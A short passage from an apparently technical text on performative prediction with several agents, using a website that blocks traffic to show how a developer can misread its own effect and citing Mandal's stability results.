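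Finally, other agents may change their behavior during the test. Suppose a developer has half of the traffic and doubles its rate from 0.1 to 0.2, while everyone else moves from 0.1 to 0.5. The site blocks 0.8 times the average rate, so the blocked share rises from 8% to 28%. If the developer attributes the whole rise to its own change, it infers a slope of 2, although its own effect is only 0.4. If the others lowered their rates instead, the developer could miss a strong reaction from the site. When the site reacts quickly, the developer can separate its own effect from unrelated changes by randomly choosing the old or new rate each week and comparing the blocked shares.

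That comparison is no longer valid when the others adapt to the test itself. Mandal extends the learning rule for local stability to several agents and proves that the local gap still goes to zero, without assuming anything about how the environment reacts. The positive result for the global gap covers only games in which a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy, and it requires a limit on how fast that function changes with the deployed policies. There is no reason to expect that competing developers who share a website are in such a game.
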